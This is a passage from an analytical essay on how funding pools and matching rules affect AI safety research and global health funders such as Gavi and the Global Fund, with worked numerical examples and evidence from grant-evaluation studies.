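In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi, accusing it of ignoring safety. He had raised concerns about thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some vaccines, but gave no evidence, and many studies have found no related safety problem. The United States had been giving Gavi about $300 million a year, or 13% of its money, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*.

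In May 2026 Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said Gavi was moving away from vaccines with the preservative. On 29 July the State Department announced that it would release $600 million immediately, after Gavi committed to work towards replacing those vaccines. Gavi more cautiously welcomed the news that the United States "intends to release" the money. The State Department expects to regain its seat on Gavi's board. It also repeated that it would not let Gavi pass the money to the World Health Organization, according to Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian magazine.

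Congress had already approved the $600 million for 2025 and 2026, but its approval did not guarantee payment. The United States, which provided 13% of the budget, influenced which vaccines Gavi would buy for every country it supports, without having to win a board vote. If all the money arrives, Gavi will have about as much from the United States for those two years as it would have had anyway, but it has already started cutting costs.

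### The Global Fund's gap in 2026

The Global Fund is short of money again. It raised $12.64 billion in its latest round of pledges against a target of $18 billion, according to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*. That total is about 19% below the $15.7 billion that donors pledged in 2022, which is a severe fall. This comparison is more useful than the usual one, the $5.36 billion gap from the target, because a target is partly a negotiating position.

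The board has set aside $10.78 billion for countries' grants from 2027 to 2029. It also plans to move 61 disease programmes in 35 countries off its grants and onto domestic funding. On 28 October it appointed Mark Dybul, who led the fund from 2013 to 2017, to run the fund again from early 2027. His first term began just after the reforms that followed the 2011 crisis. Sassmannshausen's sources say he has strong backing from the American government, which may help keep the largest donor paying.

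Cuts by several donors have already affected patients. In countries the fund supports, programmes mostly protected HIV treatment, but the number of people taking drugs to prevent HIV infection fell from 1.4 million in 2024 to 1.1 million in 2025, according to *Ten Questions Shaping the Global Fund's Future* (Ratevosian, 2026). Malaria programmes ran out of some supplies. As in 2011, people already receiving help fared better than those who would have been next to receive it.

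### How one exit reaches every project

The exit of a large donor can do more harm in a pool than when donors fund projects separately. Suppose five donors each give £2 million a year, enough for 20 projects at £500,000 each, and no project can run on less than 90% of its budget. If one donor leaves and the pool spreads the cut evenly, every project gets 80% of its budget and none can run. If each donor had funded four projects alone, the other 16 could continue.

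| Arrangement | Projects that can continue | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each donor funds four projects of its own | 16 | The departing donor's four projects |
| The pool cuts every grant by 20% | None | Everyone |
| The pool drops its four weakest projects | 16 | The weakest projects |
| The pool renews 16 old projects before funding four new ones | 16 | All the new applicants |

A pool that loses funding does better than separate donors if it can choose which projects to drop, because separate donors have no such choice. It does far worse if it spreads the loss equally across projects. An arrangement like the Global Fund's in 2011 protects staff who already have jobs, but a young field that shuts out all newcomers for a year may lose people who would have joined it.

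One way to protect the pool against a donor leaving is to hold a reserve. The pool would need to keep £2 million unspent to cover the loss of any one donor for a year, which costs about £68,000 a year at the Treasury's discount rate.

The pool should also ask for money in advance. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, which is more than the American share of Gavi's. If OpenAI has already paid, it can only threaten not to give again, and that threat is weak because no second round is planned. A sponsor that pays in yearly instalments has more influence, even without a seat on the selection board.

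### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

On a co-funding platform, one donor's exit cannot freeze the others' grants, but the funders can still disagree about who makes the final decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned its 2026 round for a single funder, Jaan Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz then joined the main round, making it the first SFF had run for more than one funder.

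SFF had estimated that a side track called Freedom would receive $2 million to $4 million. It received $31 million, more than twice as much as the main track, so the published estimates were a poor guide for anyone deciding where to apply.

Twelve evaluators recommended grants, but Survival and Flourishing Corp declined to handle some of them. The company's process drew a backlash from some of the evaluators. The company says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. According to Manifund, it also doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The first rule is easy to apply, but the second could cover a lot of ordinary campaigning, depending on who interprets it.

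To help with the disputed cases, the company asked outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and mark each positive, negative or abstain. It invited groups it had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and particularly values the opinions of groups active in the same area as the grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. Nine took part, but the company has named only four: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Their opinions are not binding. Manifund reports that the company had earlier wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

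Groups in the same area know the most about an applicant, but they may also compete with it for money. Five of the nine members are unnamed, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether a rival gave an opinion. SFF could fix much of this by naming the members and telling each applicant how many opinions were negative and why.

SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid Wentworth an early grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Private donors are free to change their minds like this, so grantees should not hire anyone based on a published recommendation until the money arrives.

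An evaluator from one of SFF's annual rounds complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process is slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator guesses that the funding decisions achieve more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. If the true figure is only slightly above half, a better process would be worth nearly as much as doubling the budget. But this is one person's guess, and it covers the grants SFF makes, not the ones it blocks.

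### Hosts and administrators

The organisation that holds a fund's money can shape the fund as much as its donors do, though donors rarely ask about it. The Long-Term Future Fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that carried the legal risk of the fund's grants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the fund's managers described years of friction over this. Many of the grants that most excited the manager were legally awkward, such as those for individuals, companies or work close to politics. These grants took a lot of time and created risk for the charity.

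The manager ended up "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". This had the effect of a veto but left no record of a vote, because the manager never proposed the ideas that didn't fit. The manager thought the charity's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it. The other reasons to close the fund were that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable and that AI safety had many more funders than in 2017.

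The managers also chose what would happen to the remaining $3.7 million. A rule like the Global Fund's would have returned it to the donors, which would have been laborious for a fund that had taken small donations for nine years. Instead, the managers sent most of it through Lightcone Commons, whose founder, Oliver Habryka, was also one of the fund's managers. The fee waiver was meant to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but a reader replied that the larger conflict was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

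When a fund closes, it also affects the funds that give to it. The charity Giving What We Can runs a Risks and Resilience Fund, which passed its donors' money to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are closing. According to the charity's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, money it received before October would still go to the two funds' final rounds in late 2026. After that it needs new grantmakers. It hopes to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by 1 November.

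The AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator when the Meridian Institute closed and the Frontier Model Forum took over. One of the fund's purposes is to enable independent tests of advanced AI models, but the makers of many of those models now run it through their own industry body. Nothing public suggests that they have steered a grant. But a donor who valued Meridian's independence would now be paying into a fund that lacks it. A donor agreement could protect such donors by requiring their consent before a sponsor takes over the administration, or by letting them reclaim unspent money if it does.

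### Company money and independence

Some of the research that AI companies fund will evaluate their own products. Suppose a company supplies a third of the pool that pays a nonprofit's staff, and the nonprofit finds that the company's new model helps people write dangerous computer viruses. Even without pressure from the company, a director who hopes for another grant next year may delay the report by a month and soften its language. The pool may also fund research on questions the companies like, such as how to make models more reliable, and little on whether they should release those models at all.

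Companies can also set the rules on who may apply. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. According to Manifund, small startups are eligible only if they do not sell AI training data, which excludes Mercor's smaller competitors. This is unlikely to do much harm to safety research, but it shows that a company's commercial interests can shape eligibility even when the fund has a good purpose.

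Having someone else choose the projects, as at the Alignment Project, is the usual reply to this concern. It deals with favouritism in a particular round but does much less about the next one, because a company can still decide whether to pay for it. The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund learned to avoid awkward grants without being told to, and the staff of a company-funded pool could do the same. That pressure would be considerably weaker if the company paid for several years of grants in advance and could not reclaim the money.

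Another response is to mix sponsors. This helps when research concerns one company's product, since its rivals have no reason to protect it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all sponsor the Alignment Project, and each could gain if the others' weaknesses became public. Mixing companies helps much less on questions where they share an interest, such as whether governments should require licences for advanced models. Governments and foundations are the useful co-sponsors for those questions, although a government that wants a strong AI industry has interests of its own.

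Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from the major AI companies and their employees. This suits a fund that pays for policy work, where an accusation of bias can do as much damage as real bias. But it may greatly limit the fund's resources, because much of the new money for AI safety is likely to come from those employees. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention outside investors who hold shares in AI companies.

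On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that by default it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that no financial interest in these companies affects Coefficient's funding of AI policy. Manifund reports that, according to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares' future value is uncertain.

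This is a sensible rule, since a malaria charity has no say over AI policy grants. But it is only a default, and it covers only the investments that Coefficient and Good Ventures make, not a donor's whole fortune. If Austin Chen is right that Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on the value of AI companies, a policy that hurt those companies would still reduce the money available for grants. Coefficient's staff might also want a company they had backed to succeed, even if they owned none of it.

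### One dominant funder or several

Much of the argument over control concerns Coefficient, which gave nearly seven times as much as the next largest funder on Manifund's list in 2025. Some people who advise donors see AI safety as close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and would rather have two funders of Coefficient's present size than one twice as large.

Their main worry is dependence on one funder. If Coefficient drops a group that relies on it for most of its budget, often no other funder could take over. Groups may therefore plan their work around what one programme officer will think. A mistake or scandal at the dominant funder would also affect all its grantees at once, as happened on a smaller scale when the crypto exchange FTX failed in 2022 and its foundation collapsed. Size can also be a practical problem, because a team that examines $100 million grants is not well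 placed to examine $100,000 ones quickly.

There are good arguments for having one large funder. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a second large foundation might hire its staff from the first, and they would bring the same opinions. Two funders can also pay for the same project by accident or bid up the pay of the same senior researchers. A single funder has less reason to bid up pay, although the $160 million grant to Resolution shows that it can still push pay up.

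The most serious objection is that one enthusiastic funder is enough to start a harmful project. To estimate how much this matters, suppose each funder judges independently and has enough money for everything it approves. Each has a 60% chance of backing a given good project and a 5% chance of backing a given harmful one.

| Independent funders | Chance that the good project gets money | Chance that the harmful project gets money |
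|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 54% |

With these numbers, a second funder raises the good project's chance of being funded by 24 percentage points and the harmful one's by five. If there are as many harmful proposals as good ones, adding the second funder does more good than harm unless a harmful project does about five times as much damage as a good one does good. Going from five funders to 15 adds almost nothing to the good project's chance and more than doubles the harmful one's. The case is therefore strongest for a handful of large funders who consult each other before funding anything risky.

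The calculation depends on funders having money to spare. If money were tight, two half-sized funders would each have to turn down more projects, and the gain would be smaller. At present, grantmakers' time and good projects seem scarcer than money. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and it would struggle to grow to several times that size in two years even if new donors offered it the funds. Coefficient has said that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. A plausible reason is that some groups need money from someone other than their main funder.

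A donor with £1 million can't create another funder like Coefficient, but it can pay for an independent judgment about which research to fund. A pool provides this only if its evaluators are willing to fund work that Coefficient has turned down, so a donor should ask how often they have done so. A pool can be independent in this way even with Moskovitz's money, since evaluators from outside Coefficient guide how it is spent at SFF and Lightcone Commons, but a pool that relies on his money would be vulnerable if he changed his mind.

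Most donors rich enough to match Coefficient got their money from AI companies. Funding from the OpenAI Foundation, already the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. But groups that test OpenAI's models would then have a large funder whose wealth depends on how well those models sell.

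## Funding rules meant to prevent displacement

Donors can try to prevent displacement by paying only if others pay, limiting any one donor's share, requiring the recipient to maintain its own spending, leaving part of a budget unfilled, or restricting the gift to one purpose. Nearly all of these rules act on w, the share that other funders withdraw. They do little about d, because a donor that would have spent £1 million on safety research anyway can spend the same £1 million under a condition that looks strict.

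### Matching conditions

A match is supposed to make w negative by persuading other donors to give more than they had planned. Suppose a donor has £1 million for a new alignment group, and the group's other supporters would give £600,000 without prompting. The donor could give the money outright, or promise it only if the others together give £1 million.

| What happens | Others give | Donor gives | Group receives |
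|---|---|---|---|
| The donor sets no condition | £600,000 | £1 million | £1.6 million |
| The others stretch to meet the condition | £1 million | £1 million | £2 million |
| The others guess that the donor will pay regardless, and it does | £600,000 | £1 million | £1.6 million |
| The others stretch to £800,000 and the donor keeps its word | £800,000 | £0 | £800,000 |

The condition adds £400,000 in the second row only because the others would otherwise have given less and believed that the donor would keep its money. If they had planned to give £1 million anyway, the group would have received £2 million with or without the condition. A bluff can work, but probably not twice with the same people. A sincere threat gains £400,000 when it works and loses £800,000 when the others fall short, so it has to work at least two-thirds of the time to be worth making.

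The essay *the counterfactual validity of donation matching* gives a good test of whether a matching offer is sincere. In 2013 Good Ventures offered up to $5 million to match donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Suppose donors had given only $4.5 million. If Good Ventures would have given the charity the remaining $500,000 anyway, nobody's donation increased the amount Good Ventures gave.

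The group's extra money can also be taken from other safety research. If half of the extra £400,000 is, the field gains £200,000 and w is −0.2.

### Tallinn's offers

Jaan Tallinn promised $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that other funders contributed another $10 million. The Lightcone Commons launch announcement also listed the other funders' tentative amounts, which total about $14.3 million and so already met the condition when it became public. Moskovitz was the only one of these funders whose withdrawal alone would have broken the condition, since the rest had tentatively offered about $9.3 million.

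The condition may have influenced other funders earlier, in private conversations that left no public record. But about $2 million of the others' money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which would have spent it on similar projects anyway. SFF's main round was also an obvious alternative use for Tallinn's $10 million, since he was paying for more than half of that round that year. If the condition had not been met, much of his money would probably have reached safety projects by another route.

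The condition also can't explain why the round grew to about $45 million, because once the other funders had contributed $10 million, further contributions from them released no more money. According to Manifund, the platform's site no longer lists most funders' amounts, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the rest.

Tallinn has offered to partly match other funders' contributions to a prize for starting inspections in which leading AI companies help check one another's security before releasing new models. The prize is worth $5 million to $20 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn will pay at least $5 million, plus up to another $5 million at a 1:2 rate with other funders. The $20 million maximum implies that he adds $1 for every $2 they give, so they would have to give $10 million for him to pay the full additional $5 million.

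A funder who gives $2 million therefore raises the prize by $3 million. The extra $1 million adds to safety research funding only if Tallinn would not have given it to the field anyway. The prize has no deadline, so money promised to it could sit unused for years while projects that are ready to start lack funding.

### Matches for single organisations

SFF began offering matches to individual applicants in its 2025 round. The applicant chooses the rate, the amount of outside money to raise and the deadline. Under the rules in SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a lot of money that was coming anyway can qualify. A donation counts even if the donor has never heard of the match, or promised the money before the match, as long as it arrives afterwards. A nonprofit expecting $200,000 from a foundation in August could ask for it in October instead and use it to claim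 the match.

SFF excludes money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders. Moskovitz is now one of them, so the rule should also exclude Coefficient Giving's grants, which would close the biggest loophole.

SFF's software also gives extra weight to applicants who ask for a match, because it counts the outside money needed to claim the pledge as part of the grant's value. A $100,000 pledge that needs $100,000 from outside can look up to twice as valuable as a plain grant. If $70,000 of the outside money was coming anyway, only $30,000 is new, so the true multiple is 1.3 and the applicant has moved ahead of others partly because of money it would have received without the match. Lightcone Commons has dropped this feature and asks evaluators to treat a match like any other evidence.

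The extra weight is easiest to justify for small groups with few other supporters. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had an SFF match of up to $26,000 and had to raise $10,000 before it could claim any of that money. The extra weight is harder to justify for organisations such as METR, a well-known nonprofit that tests AI models. SFF's 2026 list includes $775,000 outright for METR and up to $1.4 million in matching money, and METR could probably raise a good part of the outside money without a match.

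In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, ran its first fundraiser in six years, with SFF matching donations one for one up to $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, enough to claim the whole match. Nearly $1.3 million of that arrived on or after 25 December, and MIRI says many donors rallied at the end to secure the match.

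The late rush fits that account, but American donors often give in the last week of the year for tax reasons, and MIRI has no recent fundraiser without a match for comparison. New donors supplied 38% of the money. If the match brought in all of them and did not change how much returning donors gave, it added about $685,000.

Even that figure is doubtful, because in January another donor gave MIRI $2.9 million to complete its $6 million goal. If this donor would have filled whatever gap was left, every extra dollar raised in December made the January gift a dollar smaller, and the match added nothing to MIRI's total.

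### Experiments with matches and lead gifts

A donor who doesn't want to set a condition can announce the gift and hope that it encourages others. Huck and Rasul (2010) compared the two approaches in *Matched Fundraising*. They randomly assigned 14,000 customers of the Bavarian State Opera to four versions of a letter, sent in June 2006, that asked for donations to a project for disadvantaged children. One only asked for money. Another added that an anonymous donor had already promised €60,000. The other two offered to use the donor's money to add 50 cents or one euro to every euro given.

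| Letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Average gift plus match | Donors' own money per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 3.7% | €74 | €74 | €2,750 |
| €60,000 gift announced | 3.5% | €132 | €132 | €4,620 |
| 50% match | 4.2% | €101 | €151 | €4,240 |
| 100% match | 4.2% | €92 | €185 | €3,880 |

The last column is the share who gave multiplied by the average gift. These figures are rough because the differences in response rates could be due to chance. The full match raised donors' own giving by about 41% compared with the plain request, but lowered it by about 16% compared with the announced gift. Someone who makes only the first comparison would mistake the effect of a rich donor's endorsement for an effect of the match. An announced gift also reaches the charity in full, whatever other people do.

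Huck and Rasul think people who already liked the project liked it more once they saw that someone else was strongly committed. That effect is probably weaker for a foundation whose staff have read the research proposal, so the advantage of a lead gift may be smaller in AI safety than in opera fundraising.

*Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* (Epperson and Reif, 2019) reviews the experiments and finds that in most field studies people gave more of their own money under a match than after a plain request. In a mailing to one nonprofit's past donors, the increase was 19%. A summary on Steffen Huck's website, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which a match raised total giving by 37%. The summary attributes this to poor donors being more sensitive to price and recommends keeping matches for people who could not otherwise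 afford to give, a group that includes few donors to a safety pool.

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate, combining 137 results from 26 experimental papers. Charities received far more under matches, but most of the increase was the matcher's own money. The paper's figures imply that a one-for-one match raises donors' own gifts by about 18%. Studies with large effects seem more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowers the combined estimate for matches and tax-style rebates by about two-fifths, which would reduce the 18% to roughly 10%. The paper leaves out all-or-nothing conditions like Tallinn's at Lightcone Commons, so those remain largely untested here.

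If the alignment group's supporters gave 10% to 18% more, their total would rise from £600,000 to between £660,000 and £710,000. The donor would match that amount, and the group would get £1.3 million to £1.4 million, less than the £1.6 million it would have with an unconditional gift. If the donor spent the remaining £300,000 or so on other safety research, the field would gain at most £60,000 to £110,000 compared with the unconditional gift. If the donor spent it on something else, the field would lose about £200,000 to £300,000.

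### A cap on one donor's share

The best-known cap comes from a 2003 US law that barred the United States from supplying more than 33% of all contributions to the Global Fund. Congress extended the limit several times, and the 2024 extension ran to March 2025. While the cap binds, every $2 from other donors releases another $1 of US money, so it works like a permanent 50% match and is likewise meant to push w below zero. In 2004 the cap held back nearly $90 million that Congress had approved for the fund.

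The pledges are a rough test of whether the cap led anyone to give more. The last column shows, for each round separately, how much other donors would have had to give to release the whole American pledge.

| Round | American pledge | Other donors' pledges | Needed from other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 2022 | $6.0 billion | $9.7 billion | $12.0 billion |
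| 2025–26 | $4.6 billion | $8.0 billion | $9.2 billion |

Between 2019 and 2022 the United States raised its offer by 28%, so other donors could release much more American money by giving more. Their pledges rose by only about 4%. This is weak evidence, because the strong dollar in 2022 made other countries' pledges look smaller, and those pledges might have fallen without the cap. But it does not support the idea that the cap strongly raises other donors' giving.

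The cap gives other donors no reason to step in when the largest one cuts back. When the American pledge fell to $4.6 billion, other donors needed to give only $9.2 billion, instead of $12 billion, to release all of it, so the cap no longer encouraged them to give more than that. When the cap is binding, cuts by smaller donors also reduce the American contribution, so a $200 million cut by Germany would force a $100 million cut by the United States.

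Donors can get around a cap by counting pledges they never pay or by overvaluing donated goods. In an AI safety pool, the obvious way to overvalue a donation would be to count computing credits at list price. The capped donor can also spend money outside the fund, as the United States does through PEPFAR.

OpenAI's one-fifth share of the Alignment Project would fall within a cap of one-third per donor. Applying such a cap to the whole field would be a mistake. If all other funders gave $850 million in 2026, roughly the total implied by Manifund's list, the cap would let Coefficient give only $425 million of its planned $1 billion. A cap makes sense only for a pool whose largest donor has other good ways to spend on the same cause.

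### Co-financing and planned exits

A co-financing rule makes the recipient pay part of the cost. It acts on w, where the money that might be withdrawn is the recipient's own budget.

Gavi requires the poorest countries to pay 20 US cents per vaccine dose, and richer ones to pay a growing share of the price until they cover all of it and leave the programme. Gavi can easily check whether a country has paid, and one that misses a payment goes into default and can eventually lose support. Most countries pay, but a government can do so without increasing its total health spending. For example, if it spends $100 million on health and takes its $2 million payment to Gavi from its clinics' budget, it still spends $100 million.

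The Global Fund tries to detect displacement by looking at more of the budget. Under a policy its board adopted in 2016, a country gets part of its allocation, usually at least 15%, only if the government commits additional money. The fund also expects the government's total health spending to rise over time. Staff check the commitments against budgets and spending reports, often when the country next applies. This is a better test of displacement, but it relies on government spending records, which are often incomplete. Governments can also relabel old spending as a new commitment, or budget money they never release.

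Both funds also set dates for countries to leave. Ibrahim reports in *The Global Fund at a Crossroads* that upper-middle-income countries, and some lower-middle-income countries with lighter disease burdens or stronger economies, are due to move gradually off the fund's support. A known date gives a finance ministry time to plan, but it also lets other donors plan their own departures, which may partly explain why they tend to cut health aid when Gavi does.

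For a university, the equivalent would be a promise to keep existing posts. Suppose it pays three alignment researchers £80,000 each, and a pool then gives the group £500,000 to hire two more. If the university lets one of its own posts lapse, 16% of the grant has replaced university money. The pool can check named posts against the payroll each year, which gives much better evidence than a promise to contribute "in kind". A university can meet an in-kind promise by putting a price on office space and supervision it already provided.

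Displacement is harder to prevent when the sponsor is a company. A pool could ask the company to keep its internal safety budget at the current level and have an accountant confirm staff numbers and computing use in confidence. But if a £50 million budget would otherwise have grown to £75 million, the company could keep its promise while spending £25 million less than it would have. It could also meet the target by moving product testing into the safety budget. The promise should therefore refer to the company's planned budget and list what counts as safety work.

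### Leaving a gap and earmarking

Paying for only part of a project is meant to lower w by leaving room for other funders. Suppose a project needs £600,000 and is worthless without all of it. A pool could pay the full amount, or pay £400,000 and spend the other £200,000 elsewhere. If another funder fills the gap, the project and the spending elsewhere add up to £800,000 of research. If nobody does and the pool has already paid out the £400,000, only the £200,000 spent elsewhere pays for useful research. Part-funding therefore does as well as full funding when the chance of filling the gap is two-thirds. If the pool releases its share only once the rest is in place, failure mainly causes delay.

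Even when another funder covers the rest of a part-funded project, the field gains little if the money comes from that funder's fixed safety budget. Part-funding is still useful because a group with two funders is less vulnerable if one leaves. Applicants can get around the rule by asking for £900,000 when they need £600,000, and other funders can do so by waiting for the pool to cover the rest.

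Earmarking is meant to stop the pool itself from giving less to the donor's chosen purpose. It guarantees extra spending only if the gift is larger than the amount the pool already planned to spend on that purpose, and then only by the difference. The pool in the earlier example planned to spend £2 million on monitoring AI agents, so a £1 million earmark for that work guarantees no extra spending, and a £3 million earmark guarantees £1 million more. A £1 million earmark for a topic on which the pool planned to spend only £100,000 guarantees £900,000 more.

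Narrow earmarks protect donors best against displacement, but they force evaluators to pass over better projects outside the earmark, which can cancel the gain from better allocation. A pool can give donors the same protection without restricting evaluators' choices by promising to maintain its own planned spending on the topic.

### Terms for a £1 million gift

A donor could ask the pool and its other sponsors to sign something like this:

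1. Declared baseline: Before signing, each sponsor states what it would spend on outside safety research over the next two years without the fund. The fund publishes these statements with its grants.
2. Maintained budgets: Sponsors, grantees' employers and the fund itself keep to the posts and spending plans listed in an annex, or explain within 30 days why they can't.
3. Notice before exit: A sponsor gives 12 months' notice before it stops paying, and the fund gives its grantees six.
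4. Published refusals: Within 30 days of each round, the fund publishes the number, subjects and total cost of the good projects it turned down. It names them to other funders if the applicants agree.

The time costs below are estimates.

| Term | What it acts on | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline | Makes d easier to estimate and harder to misstate later | About a week if the sponsor already has a budget paper |
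| Maintained budgets | Lowers w | Two to four weeks for letters from finance offices, which can overlap with evaluation |
| Notice before exit | Gives others time to replace lost money | None at first, but a sponsor can't quickly move its money to something more urgent |
| Published refusals | Lowers w by showing other funders which projects still need money | Two or three days of staff time after each round, with no delay to grants |

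Together these terms might delay the first payment by a month. Delaying £1 million by a month costs about £3,000 at the Treasury's discount rate. If the terms lower w from 0.25 to 0.2, they add about £26,000 of research at the invented values, far more than the delay costs. For a £50,000 grant to a new researcher, the same improvement is worth about £1,300, probably less than the paperwork costs. A fund that exists to pay people within days should ask its sponsors for these terms, but not its grantees.

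The terms also need a penalty for breaches. Publishing the breach and barring the offender from the next round would be fairer than withholding a later instalment, which hurts researchers when the offender may be a company or a university's finance office. Lightcone Commons similarly bars funders who fail to pay.

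## How to test a fund's effect after the grants are made

Funds usually report how many projects they paid for and how many papers came out of them. Neither number shows how much of the research would have happened without the fund. A pool that pays for 60 projects will report 60, even if 40 of them would have gone ahead with other funding.

Comparing grantees with all rejected applicants can overstate a fund's effect, because evaluators pick the stronger teams. Suppose strong teams write six papers in three years and weak teams write two, with or without a grant. If the fund picks the strong teams and rejects the weak ones, its grantees will publish three times as much, even though the grants made no difference.

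A fairer comparison is with near misses, the applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Evaluators' scores are rough, so the teams ranked 60th and 61st probably differ very little, except that one got the money. When a fixed cutoff score separates the two groups, economists can use regression discontinuity, which means plotting an outcome, such as papers written, against the score and looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff. Outcomes may rise steadily with score anyway, but only the grant should make them jump at the cutoff.

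### Gavi's income line

At first, Gavi supported only countries whose national income in 1998 was $1,000 per person or less. It chose this cutoff in 1999, so no government could have adjusted its income to qualify. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) used the cutoff to test whether Gavi's free vaccines led to more vaccinated children.

They illustrate the method with Ukraine, which qualified at $980, and the Philippines, which didn't at $1,050. In 2000 Ukraine vaccinated 4% of infants against hepatitis B and the Philippines 7%. In 2004 Gavi sent Ukraine enough doses for 81% of its infants and sent the Philippines none. By 2005 Ukraine was vaccinating 97% of infants and the Philippines 49%. If Ukraine's coverage would otherwise have matched the Philippines', Gavi's doses raised it by 48 percentage points, and the doses for the other 33% of infants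 were either wasted or replaced vaccines that Ukraine would have bought itself.

Comparing two countries is weak evidence, so the main analysis covers 102 countries with incomes from very roughly $370 to $2,700 per person. The researchers first checked that the line affected which countries received Gavi's aid, and found that those just below it were about 60 percentage points more likely to receive aid in a given year than those just above it. They also found no jump in vaccination rates at the line in 2000, before the aid began, though the sample for that check was small.

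The results differed by vaccine:

| Vaccine | Infants that Gavi's doses could cover, in a country just below the line | Estimated rise in coverage | Estimated displacement and waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 66% | 0.9 points | 59 points |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | Fewer than for hepatitis B | None detected | About 30 points |
| Hib, a cause of meningitis | 35% | 16 points, not statistically significant | None detected |
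| Rotavirus and pneumococcal disease | Few, because these vaccines came late | 1 to 3 points, not statistically significant | None detected |

The Ukrainian example was therefore misleading. On average, Gavi's hepatitis B doses near the line hardly raised coverage, and Dykstra and colleagues found little sign that countries wasted them. Most of the doses went to children their governments would have vaccinated anyway. The estimate is very uncertain. The data are also consistent with a true gain of 20 points in hepatitis B coverage, but not with a gain equal to the doses delivered.

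Price probably explains much of the difference between vaccines. In 2001 the hepatitis B vaccine cost about 30 cents per child and the one for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough about 10 cents, while the newer vaccines cost several dollars. In a summary for the Center for Global Development, the researchers call this partly good news, because most middle-income countries will buy a very cheap life-saving vaccine with or without aid. Gavi also made some displacement unavoidable by sending enough doses for nearly every infant, so a government that kept buying its own would have had more than it needed.

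The evidence that Gavi's money raised coverage of the newer vaccines comes mostly from a second model. It relies on small countries receiving more aid per child than large ones, and assumes that without the aid, the link between population and vaccination would be the same on both sides of Gavi's income cutoff. In this model, providing enough doses for every infant raised Hib coverage by about 72 percentage points and rotavirus coverage by about 100. Both results were statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, so I would treat them as encouraging but not settled.

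The study also shows how much a simple count can overstate a fund's effect. Gavi said it had helped to immunise an additional 440 million children since 2000. Taking this to mean that none of them would have been vaccinated without Gavi assumes that vaccination rates would otherwise have stayed flat. But hepatitis B coverage rose by about 43 percentage points in countries just above the eligibility line.

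A test at the eligibility line measures Gavi's effect only in countries near it, which were the richest that Gavi supported and the most able to pay for their own vaccines. Maruta and Afoakwah (2022), in *Saving children's lives through interventions*, compared countries over time and found that Gavi reduced child deaths, with larger effects in poorer countries. Shastry and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, used differences in when Gavi's support for each vaccine began, and estimated that it raised coverage by an average of 3 percentage points. Even if that is right, it is a small gain for a programme that often supplied most of a country's doses. The comparison can also understate Gavi's effect if its large orders lowered prices for countries above the line. The price of a hepatitis B dose fell from 55 cents in 2000 to 19 cents in 2010.

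A similar pattern is likely in an alignment pool, where the grants that add the least research are probably those for cheap, proven work that is popular with other funders.

### Near misses in American medical research

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied the same idea to research grants in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011). They studied applications for the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the institutes fund mostly in order of score until the money runs out, so Jacob and Lefgren could compare scientists with similar scores on either side of the funding line.

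Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Scientists who missed out still published about 14 papers in that time. The paper's explanation is that researchers who don't get an NIH grant find money elsewhere. The data didn't cover all of that other money, so the estimate probably understates the effect of research funding.

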